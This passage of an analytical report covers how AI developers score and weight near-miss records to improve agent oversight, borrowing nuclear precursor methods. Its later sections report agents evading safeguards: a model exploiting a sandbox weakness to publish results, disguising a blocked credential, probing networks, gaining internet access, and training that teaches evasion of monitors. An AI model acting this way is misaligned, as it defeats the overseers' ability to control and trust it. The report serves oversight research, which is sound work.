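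Lineage would let a team avoid splitting replays of the same incident between a monitor's training and test sets. If 40 replays of one incident go into training and 10 into the test, the monitor is tested on a situation it was trained on, so all 50 should go into the same set.

The lineage record should also identify the model that assigns the labels. Anthropic used one model to grade flagged sessions from both auto mode and manual approval. This keeps the standard consistent, but any systematic mistake can affect both groups. The risk is greater when the model labels several records of the same episode. If three independent graders were each wrong 10% of the time, all three would be wrong about once in 1,000 cases. If one model with that error rate labels the alert, the ticket and the replay, and repeats the same mistake each time, such as misreading "clean up old branches", all three labels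 could be wrong in one case in ten. A label from a person who knows what the user meant would add more evidence than a fourth label from the same model.

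## How to weight sources of unequal reliability

After a team has matched its records, a single episode may have an alert, a refusal and a replay in which the deletion recurred in 15 of 50 runs. Counting each of these as one unit of evidence would be wrong, but any other weighting involves judgement. The best-documented method for scoring near misses comes from nuclear power, where engineers have argued for decades about what the scores mean.

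### Three quantities in one score

The expected harm from a recorded near miss is

P(record is true) × P(harm | event) × severity.

The first factor is the chance that the record describes a dangerous action and not a false alarm. The second is how likely such an event was to end in harm, and the third is how bad that harm would have been. Multiplying the three can give the same result for very different records, as these invented cases show.

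| Record | Chance it is true | Chance of harm | Work lost if harm occurs | Expected loss | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreviewed alert about a database | 4% | 90% | 100 hours | 3.6 hours | Check the alert |
| Confirmed attempt with several safeguards left | 100% | 3.6% | 100 hours | 3.6 hours | Test the safeguards |
| Confirmed attempt that only luck stopped | 100% | 90% | 4 hours | 3.6 hours | Fix the cause if it is cheap |

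A team that stored only the final score couldn't tell which response each record needed.

The sources also provide evidence about different factors. The user can often settle the first, a replay can provide an estimate of the second, and an investigator writing a ticket is usually the best judge of the third. Public databases of AI incidents already make some of these distinctions. Sidhu and colleagues describe one classification scheme that marks each label as "known" or "potential", and another that separates harm that has occurred from harm that may occur. Neither distinction gives a probability, but both are better than a count alone.

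### How the US nuclear regulator scores an event

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up its Accident Sequence Precursor Program in 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident. A precursor is an event that could have damaged the reactor core if more had gone wrong. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, explains that plants must report such events by law and that inspectors work permanently at every site, so compliance is "virtually absolute". The first factor is therefore close to 1. The program also considers only one kind of harm, core damage, which leaves only the second factor to estimate.

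The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2020) sets out two calculations. If an event disrupted the plant, such as a loss of outside power, analysts calculate the probability of core damage given that event and any other failures. They treat the observed failures as certain and give the remaining safeguards their usual chance of failing. If equipment was broken but nothing disrupted the plant, they calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. In this report's terms, the first calculation scores near misses and the second scores hazards.

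In August 2011, an earthquake cut outside power to both reactors at North Anna in Virginia. One reactor's steam-driven backup pump was out of service for testing, and a diesel generator at the other then failed. According to the NRC's *Results, Trends, and Insights of the Accident Sequence Precursor Program*, the event scored 3 in 10,000 for the reactor whose pump was out of service. None of the three problems alone was unusual enough to explain that score.

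An event normally counts as a precursor if it scores at least one in a million, and as "significant" if it scores at least one in 1,000. According to NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), analysts closely examined 24 of the 165 reports issued in 2024 and found nine precursors. A tenth precursor came from an inspection finding about a fault that the plant had not reported. The threshold for an upset can be higher at some plants. A transformer fire at the Waterford plant scored 6 in a million but did not count as a precursor because the threshold there was 18 in a million.

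Scoring events by risk greatly changes how much weight each one gets. Two of the 74 precursors the NRC identified between 2015 and 2024 accounted for about 65% of the total risk, but they would make up less than 3% of a plain count.

An AI company could adapt the method, although none appears to have published such a scheme. Suppose a company checked the 1,053 dangerous commands in Anthropic's study with the classifier first and then asked a person. When the classifier blocks a command, no safeguard has failed yet. Both safeguards missed 110 of the commands, so this near miss scores about 10%. When the classifier allows a command and the person refuses it, one safeguard has already failed. People approved 110 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, so this near miss scores 95%. A log would record each near miss as one stopped command, although the second came much closer to running.

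These scores still need to be multiplied by the chance that the command would have done harm if it had run.

### Can the scores be added up?

If each precursor has a known chance of becoming an accident, adding the chances should give the expected number of accidents:

accidents per reactor-year ≈ sum of scores ÷ reactor-years.

Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, defend this approach as a rough check on the detailed risk models that plants use. Core damage is too rare to measure well directly, and precursors provide many more data points. They count five core damage accidents at commercial reactors in about 15,000 reactor-years worldwide, which gives a rate of 3.3 per 10,000 reactor-years with an interval that spans a factor of ten.

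The first precursor study examined about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979 and found 169 precursors. It estimated 2.3 core damage accidents per 1,000 reactor-years, which alarmed the industry. According to a letter in the files of the NRC (1983), a review by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, concluded that this estimate was 30 times too high. But the reviewers extended the reactor-years into 1982 without adding the precursors from 1979 to 1982, which lowered the rate. They also included the expected benefit of repairs made after Three Mile Island. Counting those repairs is reasonable in a forecast, but it doesn't show that the estimate for the 1970s was wrong.

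A better objection is that the sum of the scores overestimates the rate of severe core damage, as Johnson and Rasmuson (1996) show in *The US NRC's accident sequence precursor program*. This can happen when the same accident is counted twice, once for each of the failures that cause it. Suppose a reactor loses outside power once in 10 years, its backup generator is broken 1% of the time, and core damage requires both. In 1,000 reactor-years we would expect 100 power losses and one accident. Each power loss scores 1%, for a total of 1. The generator is broken for 10 years in all, during which we would expect one power loss, so its faults also score a total of 1. The sum therefore predicts two accidents instead of one.

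A team overseeing AI agents can easily make the same mistake. If it scores every dangerous command by the chance that the monitor is down, and every monitor outage by the chance of a dangerous command, it will count each possible disaster twice.

Scoring actual accidents creates a related problem. The NRC gave Three Mile Island a score of 1 because the core was damaged. Wheatley and colleagues argue that this overcounts the accident, because the valve that stuck open might have closed, so the same circumstances would not always damage the core.

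Another dispute concerns using the same events to build the model and then to score it. Sattison explains that the early studies calculated the failure rates of safety functions from the operating record itself. Chance variation can then enter the result twice. Suppose damage requires two identical pumps to fail, and pumps happen to fail twice as often as usual during the study. There will be about twice as many precursors, and each will score twice as high because the second pump's failure rate comes from the same record. The total will be four times too high. An AI team can avoid this by measuring a monitor's miss rate in a seeded test or an earlier period, separate from the near misses it wants to score.

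Statisticians have proposed several alternatives to the simple sum. One of these, Johnson and Rasmuson's Bayesian method, uses successes as well as failures. This makes sense because a near miss shows both that a dangerous event happened and that a safeguard worked. If a classifier blocks 50 dangerous commands and misses none, the blocks are evidence that attempts are common and that the classifier is good at stopping them. A sum that fixes the classifier's miss rate in advance ignores the evidence about how well the classifier works.

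Researchers at Los Alamos compared the simple sum with three alternatives in *Core damage frequency estimation using accident sequence precursor data*, using events from 1990 to 1993. They could compare the methods only with one another, because nobody knows the true rate. A better method also cannot fix a model that omits the relevant accident. Wheatley and colleagues cite a finding that the NRC's models had not captured 30% of the non-negligible precursors between 2000 and 2010.

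The scores are therefore most useful for ranking events and for estimates to the nearest factor of ten. AI companies should expect less precision, because no model of how agents fail is as detailed as the model of a reactor.

### Indices with weights set by experts

Where no model gives the probability of harm, experts often choose the weights. For the Aerospace Performance Factor, an aviation safety index, experts compare types of safety event in pairs and judge how much worse one is than the other. The index multiplies each type's rate by the resulting weight and adds the products.

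The result can depend heavily on the weights. Suppose an airline has 40 minor and two serious events in one quarter, then 20 minor and four serious events in the next, with the same number of flights. If a serious event counts as five minor ones, the index falls from 50 to 40. If it counts as 20, the index rises from 80 to 100. Experts can choose the weight without using any accident data, yet their choice decides whether safety appears to have improved. They can agree closely on a weight and still be wrong. The only real test is whether a higher index predicts more harm later, which takes many years to establish when accidents are rare.

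*KYA* (Quadri, 2026) describes open-source software from Veldt Labs that gives AI agents a similar score, out of 100. The software adds up risk factors, then multiplies the total by up to two for combinations of factors that are worse together. Each combination has a code so that an auditor can see why the score rose. The software also records findings from simulated attacks in the same log as events from real use.

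Showing the reasons for a score is useful, but because scores are capped at 100, two agents can both score 100 when one is much more dangerous. Quadri reports that the software detected 89% of 1,200 adversarial probes. This detection rate doesn't show whether an agent that scores 80 causes more harm than one that scores 40. Simulated and real findings can safely share a log only if each entry keeps its source, so that later users can weight them differently.

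### Combining records with likelihood ratios

Probability theory gives a way to weight alerts and refusals by their measured error rates. A likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing a record if the action is dangerous, divided by the chance of seeing it if the action is harmless. Then

odds after the record = odds before × likelihood ratio.

Anthropic's published figures give rough values, but only for illustration, because they come from different tests and user groups. The illustration also assumes that nearly all the requests users refuse in ordinary work are harmless.

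| Record | Chance if dangerous | Chance if harmless | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocks | 83% | 0.4% | About 208 |
| Classifier allows | 17% | 99.6% | 0.17 |
| User refuses | 13.6% | 3% | 4.5 |
| User approves | 86.4% | 97% | 0.89 |

If 20 actions in 100,000 are dangerous, a block raises the probability of danger to about 4%, which matches the classifier's precision at that rate. An approval hardly changes the probability. The absence of an alert cuts the odds of danger to about a sixth of what they were, but only if the monitor was running and checked that action.

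A source's likelihood ratio varies between settings. In Ji and colleagues' benchmark of ambiguous requests, the ratio for a block was only 0.93, which made a block very slightly reassuring. A team that applied the value of 208 to such requests would wrongly treat a block as strong evidence of a problem.

Multiplying the ratios from several records is valid only if the records' errors are independent among dangerous actions and among harmless ones. Suppose a company adds a second monitor with the same error rates as the first. If the two monitors' errors are independent, we would expect both to flag about 14 dangerous actions and fewer than two harmless ones in every 100,000. An action flagged by both would then have a 90% probability of being dangerous.

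Now suppose the second monitor is a similar model that reads the same transcript. Of the actions the first monitor flagged, it flags 95% of the dangerous ones and, because it makes similar errors, half of the harmless ones. Both monitors would then flag about 16 dangerous and 200 harmless actions, so an action flagged by both would have a 7% probability of being dangerous. The second alert adds very little evidence, but a team that multiplied the ratios would be almost certain that the action was dangerous.

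The NRC has to guard against a similar error. It tracks precursors in one program and significant industry events in another, and warns that the two are not independent indicators because they share some data.

To avoid the problem, a team can treat each combination of results as a single record. It would run both monitors on a sample of actions that people have carefully labelled, then count how often both, either one alone, or neither flags a dangerous or harmless action. Two sources give four combinations and four sources give 16, so some combinations will be too rare to measure. In those cases, using the strongest single record is safer than multiplying several.

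### Discounting simulated data

Simulation produces failure rates, not verdicts on single actions, so it needs a different kind of weight. In 2000 the statisticians Joseph Ibrahim and Ming-Hui Chen described the power prior, a method for borrowing from older data when analysing a new study. With simulated data in place of the older data, it is

posterior ∝ L(real data) × L(simulated data)^a × starting prior,

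where L is the likelihood, which measures how well a given failure rate explains the data, and *a* is the discount weight, between 0 and 1. If the starting prior is flat, the most probable rate is

(real failures + *a* × simulated failures) ÷ (real sessions + *a* × simulated runs).

If each simulated run has a weight of 0.1, ten runs count as much as one real session. Suppose an agent fails 20 times in 100,000 simulated runs and twice in 50,000 real sessions.

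| Discount weight | Calculation | Failures per 100,000 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 ÷ 150,000 | 14.7 | 10 to 22 |
| 0.1 | 4 ÷ 60,000 | 6.7 | 3 to 17 |
| 0 | 2 ÷ 50,000 | 4.0 | 1 to 14 |

Giving the simulation data full weight produces the narrowest interval relative to its estimate, but that precision is misleading if the simulation is unrealistic, as it probably is here. If the true rate in real use were 20 per 100,000 sessions, as in the simulation, the chance of seeing two or fewer failures in 50,000 sessions would be about 0.3%.

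Giving a biased simulator less weight reduces its influence but doesn't correct the bias, so any weight above zero still pulls the estimate towards the simulator's rate. If a simulator has consistently given rates five times too high for this kind of failure, the team should first divide its rate by five and then apply the discount weight to the corrected rate.

Past forecast errors offer a way to choose the weight without relying on instinct. A company that has compared its simulated rates with later outcomes, as OpenAI has done for chat models, can calculate how much its forecasts vary around the truth. One proposed formula, which treats the simulation as only as informative as its track record, is

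*a* = 1 ÷ (1 + simulated failures × τ²),

where τ² is the variance of past errors on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's median error was a factor of 1.5. If the errors follow a bell curve on that scale, τ² is about 0.36. With 20 simulated failures the weight would be 0.12, and the estimate in the example would be about 7.1 per 100,000.

The formula also limits how much a team can learn by running more simulations. With 200 failures in a million runs, the weight falls to 0.014 and the estimate barely changes, to about 7.4. The simulation never counts for more than about three real failures, however many runs the team adds, because extra runs reduce chance variation but do not make the simulated conditions more realistic.

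A weight of 0.12 would be too high for some failures. OpenAI's worst forecast was wrong by a factor of 21, which would almost never happen if the errors followed that bell curve. Most of its evidence also concerns chat, not agents. A team should estimate the error separately for each type of failure once it has enough past forecasts. Until then, it should report the result at several weights. If the agent looks acceptable at a weight of 0 and unacceptable at a weight of 1, readers need to know that the decision depends on how much they trust the simulation.

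### One ranking or separate displays

The main reason to combine the sources is that reviewers have limited time. If alerts, refusals, tickets and simulated failures each have their own queue, a reviewer who can read 50 records this week has no principled way to divide that time among them. With a single ranking by expected harm, the reviewer would see an alert about a likely database deletion before a trivial ticket. The NRC's screening does something similar on a larger scale, sending only 24 of 165 reports for close analysis.

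Even then, one ranking may not suit every purpose. Review is most valuable for serious records that may or may not be true, and repair for confirmed events that are likely to recur. In the first table, all three records would rank equally on expected harm, but only the alert needs a reviewer.

A combined figure can also conceal a trend worth investigating. Over the ten years to 2012, the rate of all precursors showed no significant trend (p = 0.32), but the rate of those scoring at least one in 10,000 rose significantly (p = 0.0042), with one such event from 2003 to 2009 and seven from 2010 to 2012. Another annual report from the NRC describes the total risk from precursors as falling while the number at one type of reactor was rising.

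The NRC therefore publishes both. Its index adds up the risk from all precursors, and the NRC's *ASP Trend Analysis Guidance* describes separate trends for eight overlapping categories and for one combined category that counts each precursor once. In the latest decade the index showed no trend, but the separate figures showed 16 precursors involving diesel generators in three years, which equalled the program's record. That number is partly due to the NRC counting an event once for each reactor it affects, so a single failed generator at Susquehanna in 2024 appears twice.

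Separate displays also make false alarms more likely, because each added chart is another chance for random variation to look like a trend. If nine trends were independent and none was real, there would be a 37% chance that at least one would look significant at the 5% level. The NRC's categories overlap, so the exact figure will differ.

The team should probably use a combined ranking to decide what to review next, and separate charts to judge whether things are getting better or worse. Those charts should show each source with its own exposure, so that a rise in alerts doesn't hide a fall in refusals after a switch to auto mode. The team should also reserve part of its review time for records chosen at random. Otherwise, if the weights wrongly push one kind of near miss to the bottom of the ranking, nobody will read the records that would reveal the mistake.

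### Who should approve a change in weights

Changing a weight can make an agent look safer when its behaviour has not changed. In the example above, lowering the discount weight from 1 to 0.1 cuts the estimated failure rate by more than half. The nuclear program had this problem in 1987, when it introduced a threshold that excluded events scoring below one in a million from its main list. This removed 30 of that year's 63 precursors. Sattison concludes that the rules and models changed so much over the years that it would be wrong to read overall trends from the program's reports.

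This is one reason to have a person approve each change and to record the date, the old and new values, and the reason. Another is that automatic adjustment can reinforce a mistake. Suppose software lowers the weight of a type of alert whenever reviewers dismiss one. If tired reviewers start dismissing real near misses, the weight falls and fewer of those alerts reach the top of the queue. Reviewers then confirm fewer cases, and the software lowers the weight again.

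Quadri's software forbids automatic tuning and, by default, requires an operator's approval before applying a change recommended from outside. Customers can make the default weights stricter but never looser. This rule prevents anyone from suppressing an inconvenient source, but it is not fully safe in a ranking, because reviewers have a fixed amount of time and raising one source's weight pushes every other source down the queue.

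The person who approves a change to the weight given to each source should not be responsible for releasing the agent. When the NRC's commissioners moved the precursor program to the research office in 1998, they insisted that its functions "remain independent of licensing functions". The plant still gets a formal 60-day review of any preliminary analysis that scores at least one in 10,000. An AI company could likewise let the product team comment on proposed changes while someone else decides.

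People approve most things put in front of them, so requiring a person to approve weight changes may be a weak check. Weight changes should be rare enough for the approver to take time over each one, but a request that only states a change from 0.10 to 0.12 would be as hard to judge as a poor permission prompt. A better request would also list the episodes from the past year's records that would enter or leave the review queue under the new weights, so that the approver can ask why if a confirmed near miss drops out.

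## Whether feeding near misses back improves oversight

Near-miss records improve oversight only if someone makes changes because of them. A team could use a stream, meaning the combined, matched and weighted set of records, to make six kinds of change. Companies have published examples of most of these, though none of the examples is known to have drawn on all four sources.

| What changes | In the branch case | Published example |
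|---|---|---|
| Monitor rules and thresholds | Treat "old branches" as local unless the user says otherwise | Anthropic lets its classifier see a repository's status before a command that could discard work |
| Actions that need approval | Ask before any deletion on a shared server | Anthropic lists actions that auto mode should never approve, such as sending secrets outside |
| Test sets | Add the session to the tests for the next version | OpenAI built tests from a model's misbehaviour |
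| Reviewer training | Show reviewers the command and ask what it would delete | None known, though Mitchell and colleagues propose retraining after a missed canary |
| The agent's own training | Train the agent to ask which branches the user means | OpenAI trained a model to remember instructions for longer |
| The decision to pause | Stop all deletions on shared servers until a fix is ready | OpenAI withdrew access to the same model |

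Some of these changes are much easier to reverse than others. An engineer can withdraw a bad monitor rule within minutes, but retraining an agent takes far longer and can alter behaviour unrelated to the near miss. Malomgré and Simoens (2026), in *The Alignment Flywheel*, therefore propose turning confirmed failures into small, numbered updates to a separate safety layer. Engineers would check each update for new faults, release it in stages and roll it back if it caused trouble. The researchers have built working software for this but acknowledge that they lack evidence for all the uses they describe.

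### OpenAI's long-running model

The fullest published account of failures leading to new safeguards is OpenAI's, from July 2026. The company had given some employees monitored access to a model built to work alone on difficult problems for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they hit a restriction, but this one often looked for a way round it. In one case, it had been instructed to share results only in an internal channel, but it spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox so that it could publish them. In another, after a scanner blocked a credential, the model disguised it to get it through. OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed such behaviour.

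OpenAI paused access and made four changes. It wrote new tests based on the failures and trained the model to remember instructions, after finding that its models got worse at this in long sessions. It also added the monitor described earlier, which follows a whole session and can pause it, and made sessions easier for users to inspect. OpenAI says improving on the new tests led to safer behaviour in real use, but it gives no figures.

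Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed "a small set" of situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It did not publish the number of situations, the number of attempts or the share caught. OpenAI then restored limited access and several weeks later reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

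One of the misses was also a near miss. The model issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on its machine, but by luck the command timed out. The low rating may be fair if the machine held nothing important. But if reviewers rated what happened instead of what could have happened, the rating would make the safeguards look better than they were.

OpenAI also notes that a replay need not repeat the original action, because models behave randomly and engineers can't rebuild the situation perfectly. If engineers replay only situations where something went wrong, this variation can make a useless safeguard look effective. Suppose 100 situations each carry a 20% chance of misbehaviour, and the model misbehaves in 20 of them. If engineers replay those 20 with no new safeguards, they should expect only about four to go wrong again, which would look like an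 80% improvement. Engineers can correct for this by replaying each situation several times with both the old and the new safeguards. OpenAI does not say whether it did this.

### Did the same kind of failure come back?

Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, praises OpenAI for pausing access and publishing the details, but doubts that forgetfulness explains why a model looks for weaknesses in its sandbox. He thinks the model put finishing the task above its instructions, and that most of OpenAI's changes catch such attempts without removing the reason for them. He also points out that OpenAI did not explain why its earlier safeguards caught the behaviour only afterwards, which makes it hard to know whether the new ones would catch something unfamiliar.

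Later events partly support him. The Hugging Face breach began on 11 July, probably after OpenAI had restored access to the long-running model. The breach again involved persistent agents looking for ways past their restrictions, but it happened during security tests rather than in an employee's session. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the company's monitoring had not covered every run in which a model could use tools. Lessons from employees' sessions may therefore not have been applied to the security tests.

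After the breach, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of the computation it covers. OpenAI also now expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert from the monitor is false. In June, before this rule, on-call staff saw agents probing the research network and let the test continue.

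In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training again. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company built an offline environment and had its strongest models try to break out. The models found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI repaired before it resumed training on 1 October. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI said the exercise found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

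The outside evidence is less reassuring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told both organisations that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but neither had verified the fixes.

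The feedback may have helped even though failures recurred. OpenAI was watching more runs by September, so it may have noticed an event it would have missed in May, and its models had also become more capable. But the record contains no evidence that near misses became rarer.

### Rules that an agent writes after an incident

*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) tested a loop that runs without people. After an agent uses a tool, the software checks whether an incident has occurred, using plain-language descriptions such as "a sensitive file was copied into an unprotected folder". If one has, the agent repairs the damage where it can, ends the task, and then writes a rule to block similar plans in future. The same model, GPT-5, runs the agent, checks for incidents and writes the rules.

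The researchers drew a random sample of risky tasks for three kinds of agent and ran them in three rounds. The first round began with no blocking rules. Each later round started with the previous round's rules, which the agent could add to or refine.

| Agent | Tasks | Incidents in round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Rules at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 100 | 54 | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| Simulated household work | 100 | 67 | 5 | 2 | 11 |
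| Computer use in a browser | 50 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

The later rounds apparently used the same tasks as the first. Xiao and colleagues write of protection against "new, structurally similar risky tasks", but in the method they describe, the sampled tasks are "executed across three rounds". The results therefore mainly show that the agent stopped repeating known incidents.

Nine rules prevented 54 incidents, so most must have covered several tasks, which is some evidence of a broader effect. But Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that tasks of the same type in the coding benchmark closely resemble one another. A stronger test would have the agent write rules from half of the tasks and count incidents in the other half, including some types of danger that the rules had never covered.

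Broad rules may also block harmless work. A rule against copying any file would prevent every incident that involves copying a sensitive file, but it would also stop routine copying. Xiao and colleagues found that the software mistook none of 50 safe household tasks and 35 safe browser tasks for incidents, but they report no such test for the coding agent. They also do not say whether the agent's new blocking rules were active during these tests.

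The three rounds also had no comparison group that repeated the tasks without rules. This matters because the incident rate varied for reasons the paper doesn't explain. In the main experiment, 567 of 750 coding tasks (76%) led to an incident, compared with 54% in the first round. Variation of that size could not account for a decline from 54% to 6%, though, so the rules almost certainly caused most of the decline.

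The loop can use only incidents that its checks detect. In the main experiment, the researchers wrote the checks from the benchmark's list of dangers. OpenAI's long-running model did things that nobody had thought to test for, and this kind of loop would have missed them unless one of its checks happened to cover them.

### The retest of Anthropic's classifier

Apollo Research's work with Anthropic is better evidence that a repair can carry over to new cases, because Apollo kept some of its attacks secret. In a two-week pilot, Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) also describes recommendations that Anthropic implemented. Anthropic strengthened the classifier mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a repository was public and whether it held uncommitted work.

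As described earlier, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across all the attacks. On the secret set alone, about half of the old misses remained and about 2% of the old catches became misses:

new miss rate = 0.5 × old miss rate + 0.02 × (1 − old miss rate).

If the starting rate were 12%, the result would be about 8%. That is close to the combined 7%, which suggests that most of the improvement did not depend on having seen the attacks.

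The new misses matter more where the classifier already missed few attacks. By the same formula, an old miss rate of 12% falls to about 8%, but a rate of 2% rises to about 3%. A rate of just under 4% stays the same. If the same proportions held for every kind of attack, the repair would have made the classifier slightly worse at stopping the kinds it rarely missed. Anthropic would need to publish results by attack type and severity to rule this out.

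Some of these changes may also be random. If a classifier gives different answers to the same borderline attack, running an unchanged version twice will produce new catches and new misses in roughly equal numbers, so the net change is more informative than either figure alone. Anthropic has not published the number of secret attacks, but with 1,000 attacks and a starting rate of 12%, the repair would have gained 60 catches and lost about 18, a difference too large to be chance.

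It also does not report how often the strengthened classifier blocks harmless actions, so the classifier may catch more attacks only because it blocks more actions of every kind. Anthropic warns that the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use.

A secret set of attacks loses much of its value once the developer has studied the ones the monitor missed, so each round of fixes needs new attacks. Apollo Research plans to repeat its campaigns when there are new versions of a monitor or riskier models.

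### False signs of improvement

A team that tests a repair on the cases it used to make the repair will usually see an improvement, even if the repair works nowhere else. The three rounds of *AIR* have this weakness, and so does the combined figure for Anthropic's classifier. The same problem arises less visibly when engineers read the test cases while writing new rules, because they may tailor the rules to those cases without meaning to.

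Near-miss records can also become rarer because detection has got worse. OpenAI's monitors depend partly on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper, warned that this evidence may be fragile and asked developers to consider how their decisions affect it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, now believes that the company's ability to rely on chain of thought is "progressively diminishing", according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates*. He reports that models are getting better at manipulating their reasoning and can do more without writing it down.

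As with refusals, a team can correct its alert counts by running seeded tests on each version of the agent. Developers can also test directly how easy a model's reasoning is to monitor. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced tests for this, which could show whether detection has become harder from one model to the next.

The most worrying possibility is that training teaches an agent to evade the monitor rather than behave better. If developers penalise an agent whenever a monitor flags it, the agent can reduce the penalty by doing either. The invented figures below assume that it does some of each.

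| Per 10,000 sessions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous attempts | 100 | 60 |
| Attempts the monitor catches | 80 | 12 |
| Attempts the monitor misses | 20 | 48 |

Alerts fall by 85% and the agent misbehaves less often, but more than twice as many dangerous actions get through. OpenAI's long-running model adapted to a safeguard without extra training. After a scanner blocked it, the model worked out how to disguise a credential in the same session.

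### Training agents on near misses

The best reason to train agents on near misses is that monitors don't run everywhere and don't catch everything. An agent that has learned to ask which branches a user means is safer in every session, including those where the user has turned off permission checks. Near misses also come from real work, so they include vague requests and odd system states a tester might never invent. OpenAI's experience offers some support for this approach. The company reports that training its model to remember instructions kept the model aligned for longer, but it made several changes at once and has published no measurements.

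Few near-miss records are good enough to train on, because most blocks are false alarms when dangerous actions are rare. An agent trained on unreviewed blocks would mostly be penalized for harmless actions and might learn to ask permission for everything, which would add to approval fatigue.

Training may also fail to generalise. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, Pachocki considers current alignment methods fragile, because they can fail in new settings or when developers push a model towards harder objectives. Mowshowitz warns that continuing to train a badly misaligned model could teach it to hide the problem. He suggests that it may sometimes be right to discard the run and start again, though he admits that this standard currently looks unreasonably high.

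OpenAI now trains its most capable models to be more honest about their actions and to stop exploiting weaknesses in graders and oversight. This training addresses concealment directly, but a model could still learn to exploit only the weaknesses its trainers can't see.

The case for training on near misses seems stronger when the label comes from someone who has established what the agent did and what the user wanted. In the branch case, that person would mark the deletion as wrong whether or not the classifier had blocked it, so the agent would gain nothing by evading the classifier. Keeping at least one monitor out of training would be a sensible further precaution. If alerts from the monitor used in training fall sharply while alerts from the other stay level, the agent has probably learned to evade the first. Both precautions are proposals, and neither works if the agent's conduct is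 hidden from people as well as from monitors.

### How to test a repair

Before anyone studies a new batch of near misses, the team can set aside a random share of the episodes for testing only. It should then run the old and new versions of the monitor on these episodes and on a sample of harmless actions. The held-out episodes include only dangers that have already caused a near miss, so the team can use seeded tests to cover others. The team needs to change the seeded dangers regularly, or developers will start to tune the monitor to them.

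Small test sets cannot detect modest improvements. If the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% on a set the size of Anthropic's original 52 real cases, there would be about four misses instead of six. To reliably detect a change like the one in Apollo's secret set, a team would need to run roughly 340 dangerous cases through both versions. Few companies will have that many confirmed near misses, so most will have to add synthetic cases and report the two groups separately.

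A good result on held-out cases doesn't show that harm falls in use. To test this, a company could introduce a new rule in a randomly chosen half of its sessions and compare the two groups. If serious harm occurs once in 10,000 sessions, the company would need about half a million sessions in each group to detect a halving reliably. If it instead counted every dangerous action that ran, whether or not harm followed, and these were 20 times as common, it would need about 25,000 sessions per group.

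The count has to come from a source that the new rule doesn't affect. A stricter classifier will log more blocks even when it makes sessions safer, so comparing blocks would make the safer half look worse. The company could instead run the same offline monitor on sessions from both halves and use reviewers who don't know which rule was in force.
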